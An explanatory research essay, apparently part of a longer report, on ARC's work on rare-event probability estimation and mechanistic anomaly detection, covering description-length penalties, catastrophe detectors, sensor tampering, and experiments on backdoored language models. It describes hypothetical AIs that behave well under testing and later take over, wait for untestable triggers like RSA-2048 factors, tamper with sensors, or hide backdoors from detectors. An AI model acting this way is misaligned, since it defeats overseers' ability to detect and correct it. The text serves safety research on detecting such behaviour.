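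An extra penalty can sometimes help too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied autoencoders for GPT-2 whose most important features were often slightly mixed with one dominant direction in the model's internal values. Adding a penalty on the size of the feature values reduced the share of mixed features among the top 50 from 93.6% to 73%. It also made features from different training runs more alike outside that direction. The average number of active features only went from 64.00 to 63.47, and the unexplained share of the variance from 13.94% to 13.87%, so the two sets of features would be almost the same point on a chart of error against sparsity.

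## When a penalty drops a rare bad behaviour

Under a description-length score, a rare mechanism stays in an explanation only if describing the mechanism takes fewer bits than listing the cases where it acts. This sets an exact limit on the length of the description, which depends on the number of cases and how often the mechanism acts, but not on how much harm it does.

### The length limit

Take N recorded outputs of a network, m of which are bad. An explanation that covers only the normal mechanisms predicts a normal output every time, so the sender of a two-part message must add a list of the bad cases. The number of ways to choose m cases out of N is

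C(N, m) = N! / (m! (N − m)!),

and singling out one of them takes log<sub>2</sub> C(N, m) bits. (Stating m itself takes a few more bits, which the figures below ignore.) A longer explanation might also describe the mechanism behind the bad outputs, using ℓ extra bits. If it then predicts all m cases without false alarms, the sender can drop the list. The longer explanation therefore has the lower total only if

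ℓ < log<sub>2</sub> C(N, m).

| Cases | Bad cases | Longest mechanism worth including | Bits per bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 277 bits | 27.7 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 30 bits | 30 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 11,400 bits | 11.4 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0 bits | – |

Each rare case is worth more bits because it is harder to locate, but this doesn't come close to offsetting the smaller number of cases. Pointing to one of a million neurons takes 20 bits, so a limit of 277 bits allows an explanation to name 13 neurons, with only 17 bits left to say what they do.

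A mechanism can also be worth including even if it only narrows down where the bad cases are. Suppose it picks out 1,000 suspicious inputs from the billion, and all ten bad cases are among them. The sender still has to specify which ten, but this now takes 78 bits instead of 277. The mechanism saves 199 bits, so it is worth including only if describing it takes fewer bits than that.

If the mechanism takes too long to describe, the best explanation under the penalty lists the bad cases instead. The list accounts for the sample perfectly but doesn't help predict the next bad output.

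The last row of the table is the most important for safety. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million cases produces about ten bad outputs in a billion, but 99% of samples of a million cases will contain none. In those samples, C(N, 0) is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so including the mechanism in the explanation saves nothing. Any positive penalty on length then removes the mechanism, however terrible the behaviour. Even with no penalty, explanations with and without the mechanism score the same. Leaving it out may suit anomaly detection, but it makes low probability estimation fail.

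### Deciding what to explain

A dangerous mechanism can also be active in every test without producing any bad outputs. A model might behave well in tests so that it gets deployed and can carry out a plan to do harm later. A full explanation of its good behaviour would include the plan, but "the model behaves well when tested" predicts the same outputs and is much shorter, so a simplicity penalty would favour it.

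David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, centred his 2025 critique of ARC's plan on this problem. As he describes the plan, an automatic search builds an explanation of the model during training, using a fixed percentage of the training compute. Deciding where the search should direct its effort is called *capacity allocation*. A loss function scores how important each part of the behaviour is to explain, and the search handles the easiest and most important parts first. It has to explain everything that could hide deception before the compute runs out.

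GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training text. The reasons for that lie in American politics, not in the network, so an explanation of the network should take it as given that "Obama" follows "Barack". But an explanation that also takes it as given that the model behaves nicely when tested is useless for detecting deception. Both facts are regularities in the model's behaviour, and Matolcsi knew of no rule that would distinguish them.

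Rewarding deeper explanations does not solve the problem. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search rewarded for this could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model does not use. There is no upper limit on such effort, so the search might never reach the deception.

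Matolcsi also considers explaining only the model's reasoning and ignoring its knowledge of the world. He doubts that anyone could separate the two. An auditor may also need some of that knowledge, such as the model's estimate of the chance that a signal it is waiting for will appear. And a model's reasoning, like human psychology, probably has countless quirks that the model itself could not explain. Restricting the search to what the model "knows" would exclude gravity, but in more than a year at ARC he never learned how to make that idea precise. The idea also makes little sense for the tiny networks ARC was studying, which do tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

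One reply to the critique was that ordinary training already leads a model to memorise some facts and work out others, without anyone specifying which. A language model memorises "Obama", for example, but can use what it has learned about falling objects to work out that a pear will fall. A loss function for explanations that mirrored training would take a fact as given only where the model does. It would not take deception as given, because a deceptive model arrives at deception by reasoning from its aims.

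Matolcsi answered that training is easier, since it only has to find whatever improves the model's predictions. The search for explanations has to pick out scheming, which may do nothing for performance and does not make the explanation simpler, while ignoring everything else irrelevant to performance. The length limit strengthens his argument, because if the score takes good behaviour as given, an explanation that includes the deception is longer and leaves the test results just as surprising. ARC, which now hopes to avoid capacity allocation by allowing explanations as long as the model, had no solution to this in 2025.

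### Weighting cases by harm

A researcher could give bad cases more weight. If the surprise of each bad case counts 20 times, the limit for ten cases in a billion rises from 277 bits to about 5,500, which allows a much more detailed mechanism.

Giving bad cases 20 times the weight has no effect if the sample contains none. The weighting also requires someone to recognise the bad outputs, which is difficult if the harm is subtle or comes later.

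Weighting also removes surprise accounting's protection against coincidences. With a weight of 20, a one-in-a-hundred coincidence would appear to save 133 bits instead of 6.6. Picking it out of 1,024 patterns takes only 10 bits, so the explanation would include it.

Data on rare events is also the least reliable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare ways of estimating how often small language models produce particular rare outputs. Their scoring rule can be set to give rarer events more weight, but they warn that this also gives more weight to the events whose true probabilities are least certain. The benchmark's true probabilities come from about 4.3 billion samples, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times. Chance alone typically changes such a count by about half.

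### Working backwards from a catastrophe

A different remedy is to change the behaviour that needs explaining. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A second system, the *catastrophe detector*, judges whether a suggested action would be catastrophic. ARC would build the detector from a weaker model that people trust, and would compensate for the weakness by giving it more time to think and letting it question the assistant, run experiments and flag anything it did not understand.

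Such a detector would be too slow to check every action once the assistant was in use. ARC would instead treat the assistant and the detector as one network whose only output is "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", then explain why it rarely outputs "catastrophe". The assistant's knowledge of history or physics would then matter only where it affected that output, which should make capacity allocation easier.

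This approach might also detect a risk that appears in no sample. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. The sample contains no catastrophes, but it contains examples of each condition, and these examples give a reason to include the conditions in the explanation.

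Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together in 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on the people who write the prompts, so it may not be possible to work it out from the model's weights. ARC held that an estimate need only account for what the model has learned about such connections.

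The detector can also fail, and ARC describes two ways this could happen. A clever model might find catastrophic actions that the detector, a weaker model, cannot recognise. If the detector catches none of them, a deceptive assistant looks safe. If it catches even a small share, the deceptive assistant still has a higher estimated risk than a harmless one, which is all ARC needs. The detector may also raise false alarms, much as slightly altered pictures can fool image classifiers. If false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's slips, ARC cannot use the estimate to tell the two kinds of assistant apart.

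Even with a perfect detector, someone has to trace its output back to the relevant parts of the assistant. Matolcsi wrote that ARC had no plan for doing this and that he did not think the detector had brought a solution much closer. If the detector never reports a catastrophe in the sample, there are no examples to start from, and the tracing has to rely entirely on the structure of the two networks.

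A deceptive model could also wait for an input that no tester can produce. Matolcsi discusses an old example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. It uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A model might behave well until it sees the correct factors, which would show that the date was well beyond its training. Any distribution of test inputs that researchers can construct gives those factors an astronomically low probability. Even a correct estimate of the risk would then be too small to notice, and training the model to reduce it would have no effect. ARC acknowledges the problem and hopes eventually to include in its estimates whatever the model knows about the inputs it will receive.

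### Refitting an explanation to the tail

Hilton suggested another approach in 2024, in reply to a reader's question about surprise accounting. A researcher would first look for the best explanation of the model's average loss, which should give a rich account of its general behaviour. To estimate the probability of a rare event, the researcher would then adjust this explanation using a new objective that focuses on the tail, the unusual cases in which the event might occur.

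The adjustment could be short because it builds on what the general explanation already contains. Suppose a mechanism for sabotaging code takes 5,000 bits to describe from scratch, but 4,800 of them describe planning and programming skills that the model uses routinely. The mechanism then adds only 200 bits to the general explanation, which is under the 277-bit limit for ten bad cases in a billion. The full 5,000 bits would be far over that limit.

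However, the general explanation may have left out exactly what the tail requires. ARC met this problem when designing a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from a mathematical description of the inputs instead of from samples. In principle, its loss can reflect events too rare to appear in any sample, but the loss is still an average over all inputs. In ARC's example, a "lethality" feature could be informative about the risk of catastrophe but is almost useless for describing typical inputs, so the autoencoder may never learn it. ARC wanted a loss that was more sensitive to whatever affects the probability of catastrophe, and called defining one a major open question. Refitting an explanation to the tail would require answering the same question.

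The researcher also has to specify the rare event beforehand. Someone who refits an explanation to estimate how often a model gives weapon-making instructions is unlikely to uncover a mechanism for sabotaging code.

### Experiments on rare outputs

Several teams have tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, with or without looking inside the network. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this task in language models. It used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals. The task was to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular target.

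For each model and type of input, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running the model on 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) times, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce the target.

Two of their methods used *importance sampling*. They search for inputs that make the target more likely, sample from those, and correct for having favoured them. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new sample as in the original distribution, each hit on it counts as a thousandth.

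The main alternative, *quadratic logit decomposition*, estimates how often the target occurs without having to find any input that produces it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each resulting internal state into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target.

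Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat a simpler method that extrapolated from a bell curve. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. The ranking disappointed ARC because quadratic logit decomposition was the method closest to its idea of a heuristic explanation.

ARC remained interested in such methods because searching for inputs can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the estimated probability of each is 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>.

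The ranking from 2024 also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, their loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

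Parulekar and Liu therefore replaced the loss with one that remains finite at zero and reran the methods on the same models and input types. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. They also tested a new method that, like quadratic logit decomposition, works with the network's internal states. It keeps the states that come closest to producing the target, makes random variations of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. If one state in ten passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is one in a billion.

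When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat every older method tested on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because it tends to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on how bad missing a danger is compared with raising a false alarm.

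These results are more encouraging for ARC's approach than those from 2024, but they also show why refitting to the tail is hard. The new method assumes that the internal states follow a particular statistical distribution. Some of its estimates were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal strings, and Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to a poor fit in the tail.

A recent ARC method avoids sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simple networks with random weights. The method starts with a few statistics that describe the input distribution, such as averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them. The paper compares it with ordinary sampling on networks 256 neurons wide, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is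 worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, the new method's relative error was under 30%, and it continued to beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

This is strong evidence that analysing weights can beat sampling for rare events. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no deceptive plan or secret trigger that an explanation could miss. Wu and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for random networks. For trained networks, they suggest separating the structure that training has put into the weights from the part that is still random. Capacity allocation was meant to find that structure.

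Other teams have estimated rare behaviour in chat models, where the event is a whole answer rather than a single token. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict risks in large-scale use from small tests. They generated many requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that each request would succeed. They used the ten most successful requests in a small test to extrapolate the success probability of the most successful request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

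The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that requests in real use will resemble those in the test, and that risk rises along a smooth curve. A model that misbehaves only when it sees one secret password would break the second assumption, because other requests would give no sign of what the password does.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often five small open models gave harmful answers when asked each of 313 harmful questions repeatedly. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Olmo to 17.9%.

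To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal values. They sampled answers from a mixture of the safe and unsafe versions and used importance sampling to correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

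The vector Angell and colleagues added is in effect a very short explanation of one rare behaviour, and it shows that refitting to the tail can work. But they knew which behaviour they were looking for and could calculate the vector from examples of safe and unsafe text. They also found that harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one question may be a poor guide to a similar one.

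Estimates for the rarest behaviour are still hard to check in the latest work. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution lead to severe misbehaviour, for ten open models and for commercial models that outsiders can only query. Its estimates agree closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers ran both. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer behaviour, because they had no direct measurements for comparison.

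## Can a penalty confine an explanation to the normal mechanisms?

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs an explanation of why the diamond appears on camera that stops applying when a robber has faked the picture. *MAD Agenda* proposed adding a complexity penalty to find one. Paul Christiano had proposed a different rule in 2022, which limits how much of the behaviour an explanation may leave out and does not penalise length.

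Both rules test how the model produced an output, not whether the output is unusual. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano at ARC, explained the difference in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory can measure its products and set aside any that are far from the average. But a good fake of a diamond looks just like the real thing, so measuring the picture will not help. The difference is in how the model came to predict the picture.

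### Leaving out a small share of the behaviour

Christiano's procedure, as ARC published it, has four steps:

1. Collect data in which the diamond really was safe, and explain why the model so often predicts that it will appear on camera.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the combined probability of all the bad mechanisms, such as tampering.
3. List the sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms in the explanation and ignores the others. Those that still account for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour are "plausibly good".
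4. Given a new input, check whether every plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for the diamond's appearance. If even one of them does not, flag the input.

The researcher does not know which mechanisms are bad, only that together they account for less than ε. The good mechanisms therefore account for at least 1 − ε, so the set of all good mechanisms is one of the sets the procedure checks. If every such set accounts for the new picture, then the good mechanisms can account for it without the bad ones.

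Suppose the diamond can appear on camera in five ways, and each case involves only one of them.

| Why the diamond appears | Share of behaviour | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 60% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A locked door stops the robber | 30% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A guard stops the robber | 9.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The robber's drill breaks | 0.45% | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
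| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |

With ε at 0.1%, a sub-explanation has to cover 99.9% of the behaviour. It can leave out tampering, because it would still cover 99.95%, but not the broken drill, because it would then cover only 99.55%. The procedure therefore flags only tampering. With ε at 0.6%, a sub-explanation can leave out the drill, the tampering or both, so the procedure also flags the drill, which is harmless. With ε at 0.01%, a sub-explanation can't leave anything out, so the procedure doesn't flag tampering. That choice of ε breaks the rule in step 2, because tampering has a probability of 0.05%.

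Any ε from 0.05% to just under 0.45% isolates tampering. But a researcher who cannot recognise tampering does not know whether this range exists, or where it begins and ends. If the drill broke in only 0.04% of cases, any ε large enough to catch tampering would flag broken drills too.

### A price on length instead of a threshold

Now suppose the researcher uses a fixed penalty of λ per bit and keeps the explanation with the highest score. In this example each mechanism contributes separately, so a mechanism stays in the explanation only if the behaviour it explains per bit exceeds λ.

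| Mechanism | Share of behaviour | Length in bits | Percentage points per 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 60% | 5,000 | 12 |
| Locked door | 30% | 5,000 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0.05% | 20 | 2.5 |
| Guard | 9.5% | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| Broken drill | 0.45% | 2,000 | 0.225 |

As the penalty rises, the explanation drops the broken drill first, then the guard, then tampering, so any penalty high enough to remove tampering also removes the other two. At 3 points per 1,000 bits, the explanation covers 90% of the behaviour. A monitor that flagged everything outside the explanation would flag a tenth of all cases, and 199 out of 200 flags would be false alarms. A penalty of 0.5 is worse, because the monitor would flag broken drills and miss tampering.

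Tampering might take only 20 bits to describe because the explanation already describes how the model predicts a camera's picture, and tampering only changes where the picture comes from. If tampering took more than 222 bits, it would explain less behaviour per bit than the broken drill, and some penalty per bit would remove tampering alone. So a penalty can remove a bad mechanism alone only if that mechanism happens to explain the least behaviour per bit.

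Combining a coverage target with a preference for short explanations does not reliably solve this. With a target of 99.9% of the behaviour, the shortest explanation correctly leaves out only tampering. With a target of 99.53%, the shortest explanation leaves out the broken drill, which shortens it by 2,000 bits, but still includes tampering. Christiano's procedure with the same target would flag both the drill and tampering, because it checks every sub-explanation that meets the target, not just the shortest.

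The threshold ε relies only on the bad mechanisms being rare in the clean data. A length penalty also depends on how many bits a mechanism takes to describe, and tampering does not necessarily take many. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* requires explanations specific enough to distinguish a person in front of a camera from a camera that someone has tampered with. It treats making them small or readable as a separate and probably harder goal.

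### The model that turns bad on day 50

A penalty gives the right scope when the bad mechanism accounts for none of the behaviour in the clean data. Filan asked Xu about an AI that plans to behave well for 49 days and take over on day 50. Every day it checks the date, sees that day 50 has not come, and behaves well. Its developers train it up to day 40 and then deploy it until day 60.

Filan doubted that day 50 would count as an anomaly, since the AI has been following the same plan all along. Xu replied that an explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the date check always gives the same answer in training. On day 50 the answer changes, so the explanation no longer applies. A monitor could flag the change without anyone knowing what the AI will do next. The instructions for taking over never run during training, so any positive penalty on length removes them from the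 explanation.

The test would also flag harmless changes. As Xu pointed out, an AI trained before 2024 would look anomalous the first time its input contained a date in 2024.

A deeper difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the mechanism. The explanation "The AI follows its plan for today" covers day 50 as well as day 3, and it is shorter than one that includes the date check, so a penalty on length may favour it.

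David Matolcsi makes a similar objection about scheming AIs in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second part of his 2025 critique of ARC. A schemer always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, so the same motive explains why it behaves well in training and later turns on its developers. A narrow definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but raise many false alarms, while a broad one would miss it. The schemer may also have done small harmful things during training that nobody noticed, so the betrayal may not be entirely new.

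Christiano's original proposal contains a possible answer. ARC asks what explains the *variation* in a model's outputs, not only what motive lies behind them. For example, a model that predicts videos might secretly want to maximise paperclips. In training it always decides to be honest, so its predictions vary only because its beliefs about the videos vary. After deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its predictions vary with its strategy. The motive is the same in both cases, but a different part of the model's reasoning explains the variation.

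This is a good reason to think that a constant motive need not hide a betrayal. But the argument depends on the explanation listing the decision to be honest as a separate step, and nobody has given a rule for how much detail to require. Matolcsi never understood why ARC expected a dividing line that catches schemers without many false positives to exist.

### Which parts a sub-explanation may leave out

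Christiano's procedure also fails if sub-explanations can exclude arbitrary cases. Suppose one sub-explanation could be that the locked door stops robbers except at 3:12 on a particular afternoon. It would lose almost no coverage, so it would count as plausibly good, but it would not account for a diamond that appeared at that moment. Someone could write such an exception for any input, so the procedure would flag every input.

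ARC says that choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad. In the five-way example, a sub-explanation can therefore drop the locked door altogether but cannot add an exception to it.

A limit on the length of sub-explanations could help here. Picking out one case in a million takes about 20 bits, so sub-explanations with many exceptions are long, and the limit would rule out the worst of them. It would restrict which sub-explanations the procedure considers, while ε would still set how much they may leave out.

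Even without cherry-picking, the procedure can raise false alarms if a behaviour has too many causes. Christiano imagines that ε is one in a billion and the diamond's appearance has a billion equally common causes, each a slightly different kind of object permanence. An explanation can leave out any one of them, so the procedure flags every input. He suggests making ε smaller, or having the AI choose plans so that the reasons for the diamond's safety are about as common as they normally are. He expects these false alarms to be mild and manageable.

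Making ε smaller requires cleaner data, because ε must stay above the probability of tampering. A billion causes would also undermine a simpler approach that Xu described to Filan: listing every mechanism that occurs in training and flagging anything else. After a million clean samples, he argued, the rate of false alarms should be around one in a million, because a more common mechanism would already have appeared. This is right for any single mechanism, but if there are a billion equally likely ones, a million samples reveal at most 0.1% of them, and at least 99.9% of new inputs will involve one not on the list.

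Whether this happens depends on how many different mechanisms a network has. Xu expected far fewer mechanisms than situations. A network that has learned to add will use the same method on numbers larger than any it has seen, and an AI journalist can report a coup the way it reports other news. A length penalty could help find such shared methods, since one description of object permanence is shorter than a billion separate ones. But the shared description may be broad enough to include tampering.

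### Good actions that nobody has seen before

An AI that protects people will sometimes have to do something new. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and the AI might build a shield or use the distraction to start a rebellion. Neither would resemble anything in its training. Matolcsi imagines a robber with a swarm of nanobots and a guardian AI that defeats them with its own swarm. He suspects that even a new type of drill might cause a false alarm. Others at ARC expected that only something more outlandish would cause one.

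False alarms of this kind are acceptable for some purposes. If the aim is to catch a deceptive model, people can investigate each flagged case and add it to the clean data if it turns out to be harmless. That does not work if they cannot tell whether the diamond is safe.

ARC's proposed solution uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Xu summed up the goal as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason while being in the vault "for any reason".

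Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time. The two sensors then both report a diamond in about 50% of cases, because the diamond causes both reports. If the reports were unrelated, this would happen in only 25% of cases. Suppose also that each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a diamond when there is none. If these errors are independent, both sensors will be wrong in only one in a million cases without a diamond. An explanation can therefore ignore double errors and still cover more than 99.9% of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond.

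Given a new input, the procedure looks for a sub-explanation that accounts for each sensor's report separately but not for the two reports together. There are two cases:

- **The AI builds a wall that stops a robber.** The sub-explanation must include the wall, because otherwise it cannot account for either report. The wall keeps the diamond safe. The step from a safe diamond to two matching reports must also be included, because the training data cannot be explained without it. The reports are therefore accounted for together, and the input passes.
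- **The AI tampers with both sensors.** The sub-explanation includes each act of tampering, but it can leave out the possibility that both sensors are wrong at once. It then fails to account for the two reports together, and the procedure flags the input.

Xu gave Filan an example with five levers that each cost $1 to pull. The first three together build the wall, the fourth sets off one sensor, and the fifth sets off the other. A planner whose only goal is to make both sensors report a diamond will pull the last two for $2. With the extra check, it has to pay $3 for the wall.

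A length penalty works against this solution. "If each sensor reports a diamond, then both do" is a short rule with no exceptions, and it covers tampering as well as real diamonds. The procedure has to split this rule into one for reports caused by a diamond and one for reports caused by errors, so that it can drop the second. The split version is longer and covers no more of the behaviour.

Filan also asked about a capable AI that wants both sensors to report a diamond, since its wish would be a common cause of the two reports, just as a real diamond would be. Xu answered that the explanation has to describe how the AI carried out its wish, which takes one action for each sensor. He acknowledged that this part of the argument was confusing.

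Matolcsi discusses a version of the idea in which the AI's actions are removed a few at a time. Removing half of an honest defence might let the robber take the diamond, but the cameras would agree that it was gone. Removing half of a plan to tamper with the cameras could leave one showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. He thinks the idea is clever and has four doubts about it:

- ARC has no method for removing parts of an explanation in this way. It is unclear, for instance, what a model would predict if "gravity is constant" were missing from the explanation.
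- The number of combinations grows exponentially. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million. Matolcsi worries least about this, since an efficient search might be enough.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Removing half of the hiring plan would probably mean that no tampering took place, and the cameras would still agree.
- The robber might be the one tampering. An honest AI would then have to defend every camera, and removing half of its defence would leave the cameras in disagreement. The check would flag the honest AI.

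According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts the last point as a weakness and has no solution yet.

### Whether mechanisms can always be told apart

All of these methods assume that an efficient test can distinguish one mechanism from another. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this assumption using prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and computing the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most other numbers fail after a few choices of a, but some, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

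A prime passes the Fermat test because it has no smaller factors, while a Carmichael number passes because a series of coincidences keeps the test from detecting its factors. Someone who knew only the Fermat test could not tell the two apart. If they used it to search for a prime with some unusual property, and that property was much more common among Carmichael numbers, they would probably find a Carmichael number instead. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good sensor readings may find one that tampers with the sensors if tampering is easier than doing the job.

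Mathematicians have had better tests for primes since the 1970s, but these are more complicated than the Fermat test. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers, so the Fermat test is wrong about only 0.05% of the numbers that always pass it. A length penalty could easily favour the Fermat test over a longer one that tells primes from Carmichael numbers.

Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test can tell them apart. He still saw only about a 20% chance that the general claim, that such a test always exists, has a precise version that is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, interpretability in general has the same problem, because understanding a model does not help if no efficient test for tampering exists.

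### Tests on language models

Researchers can test anomaly detection on models that they have given a second mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named a character like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names that the detectors had not seen.

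The team scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the average over detectors and the best result for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
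| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was excellent for arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. The best results overstate how well the method works, since a researcher who did not know which cases were anomalous could not have known which detector to pick. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors. On three other tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on hard questions, so there was no anomaly to find. On the population task, the correct answers for Alice-like characters also switched from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones. The sentiment task is a clearer failure, because Llama had learned the two behaviours well and the detectors still did badly.

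One detector resembled checking an input against a list of known mechanisms. It counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a new input but had never been active on the trusted ones. On Llama its average score was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for a standard measure of how far the model's internal values were from normal. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so counting new features added almost nothing. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

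Newer results are much better. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test how well trusted examples account for a new output. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on the new input and on the trusted examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the inputs probably depend on the same mechanisms; otherwise, the new output is suspicious.

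The team tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause bad behaviour. The trigger was a tag in the prompt for one model and a biography implying that the user was a software engineer for another. On the biography trigger, the new method had an AUROC of 0.98, and the best of four older methods had 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read its internal values, the new method scored 1.00 and the best older method 0.91.

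The advantage was smaller for rare backdoors in image models. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their best method for checking images one at a time scored 0.93, and the best alternative scored 0.83. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may come from the rating, which measures how much a defence reduces the backdoor's success and so cannot be high if the backdoor seldom works.

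The method also requires trusted examples that the model handles by normal mechanisms, and a threshold for raising the alarm. The team suggests, as one option, a threshold that accepts false alarms on 5% of trusted examples. If 100 in a million outputs were bad, this threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones.

These experiments are evidence that detectors can often separate two mechanisms inside a model, at least when researchers deliberately planted one of them. The experiments do not test Christiano's procedure or a length penalty, because none of the detectors builds an explanation of the behaviour and then drops parts of it.

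### An idea without a precise conjecture

ARC often works on an easier version of the problem in which anomalies are clearly defined. A slow, trusted model defines the right answers, and a faster model learns to imitate it. An anomaly is any case in which the fast model gives an answer that the slow one would not, and the task is to detect this without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that this version is much easier. A strong chess network and a search of every possible game will often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching the parts of one to the parts of the other.

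In 2023, Xu told Filan that the approach would most likely produce nothing. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, an ARC researcher writes of anomaly detection that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". The researcher cannot say how it would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can either, though many colleagues remain optimistic. According to the overview, anomaly detection is an optional part of the plan and is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.

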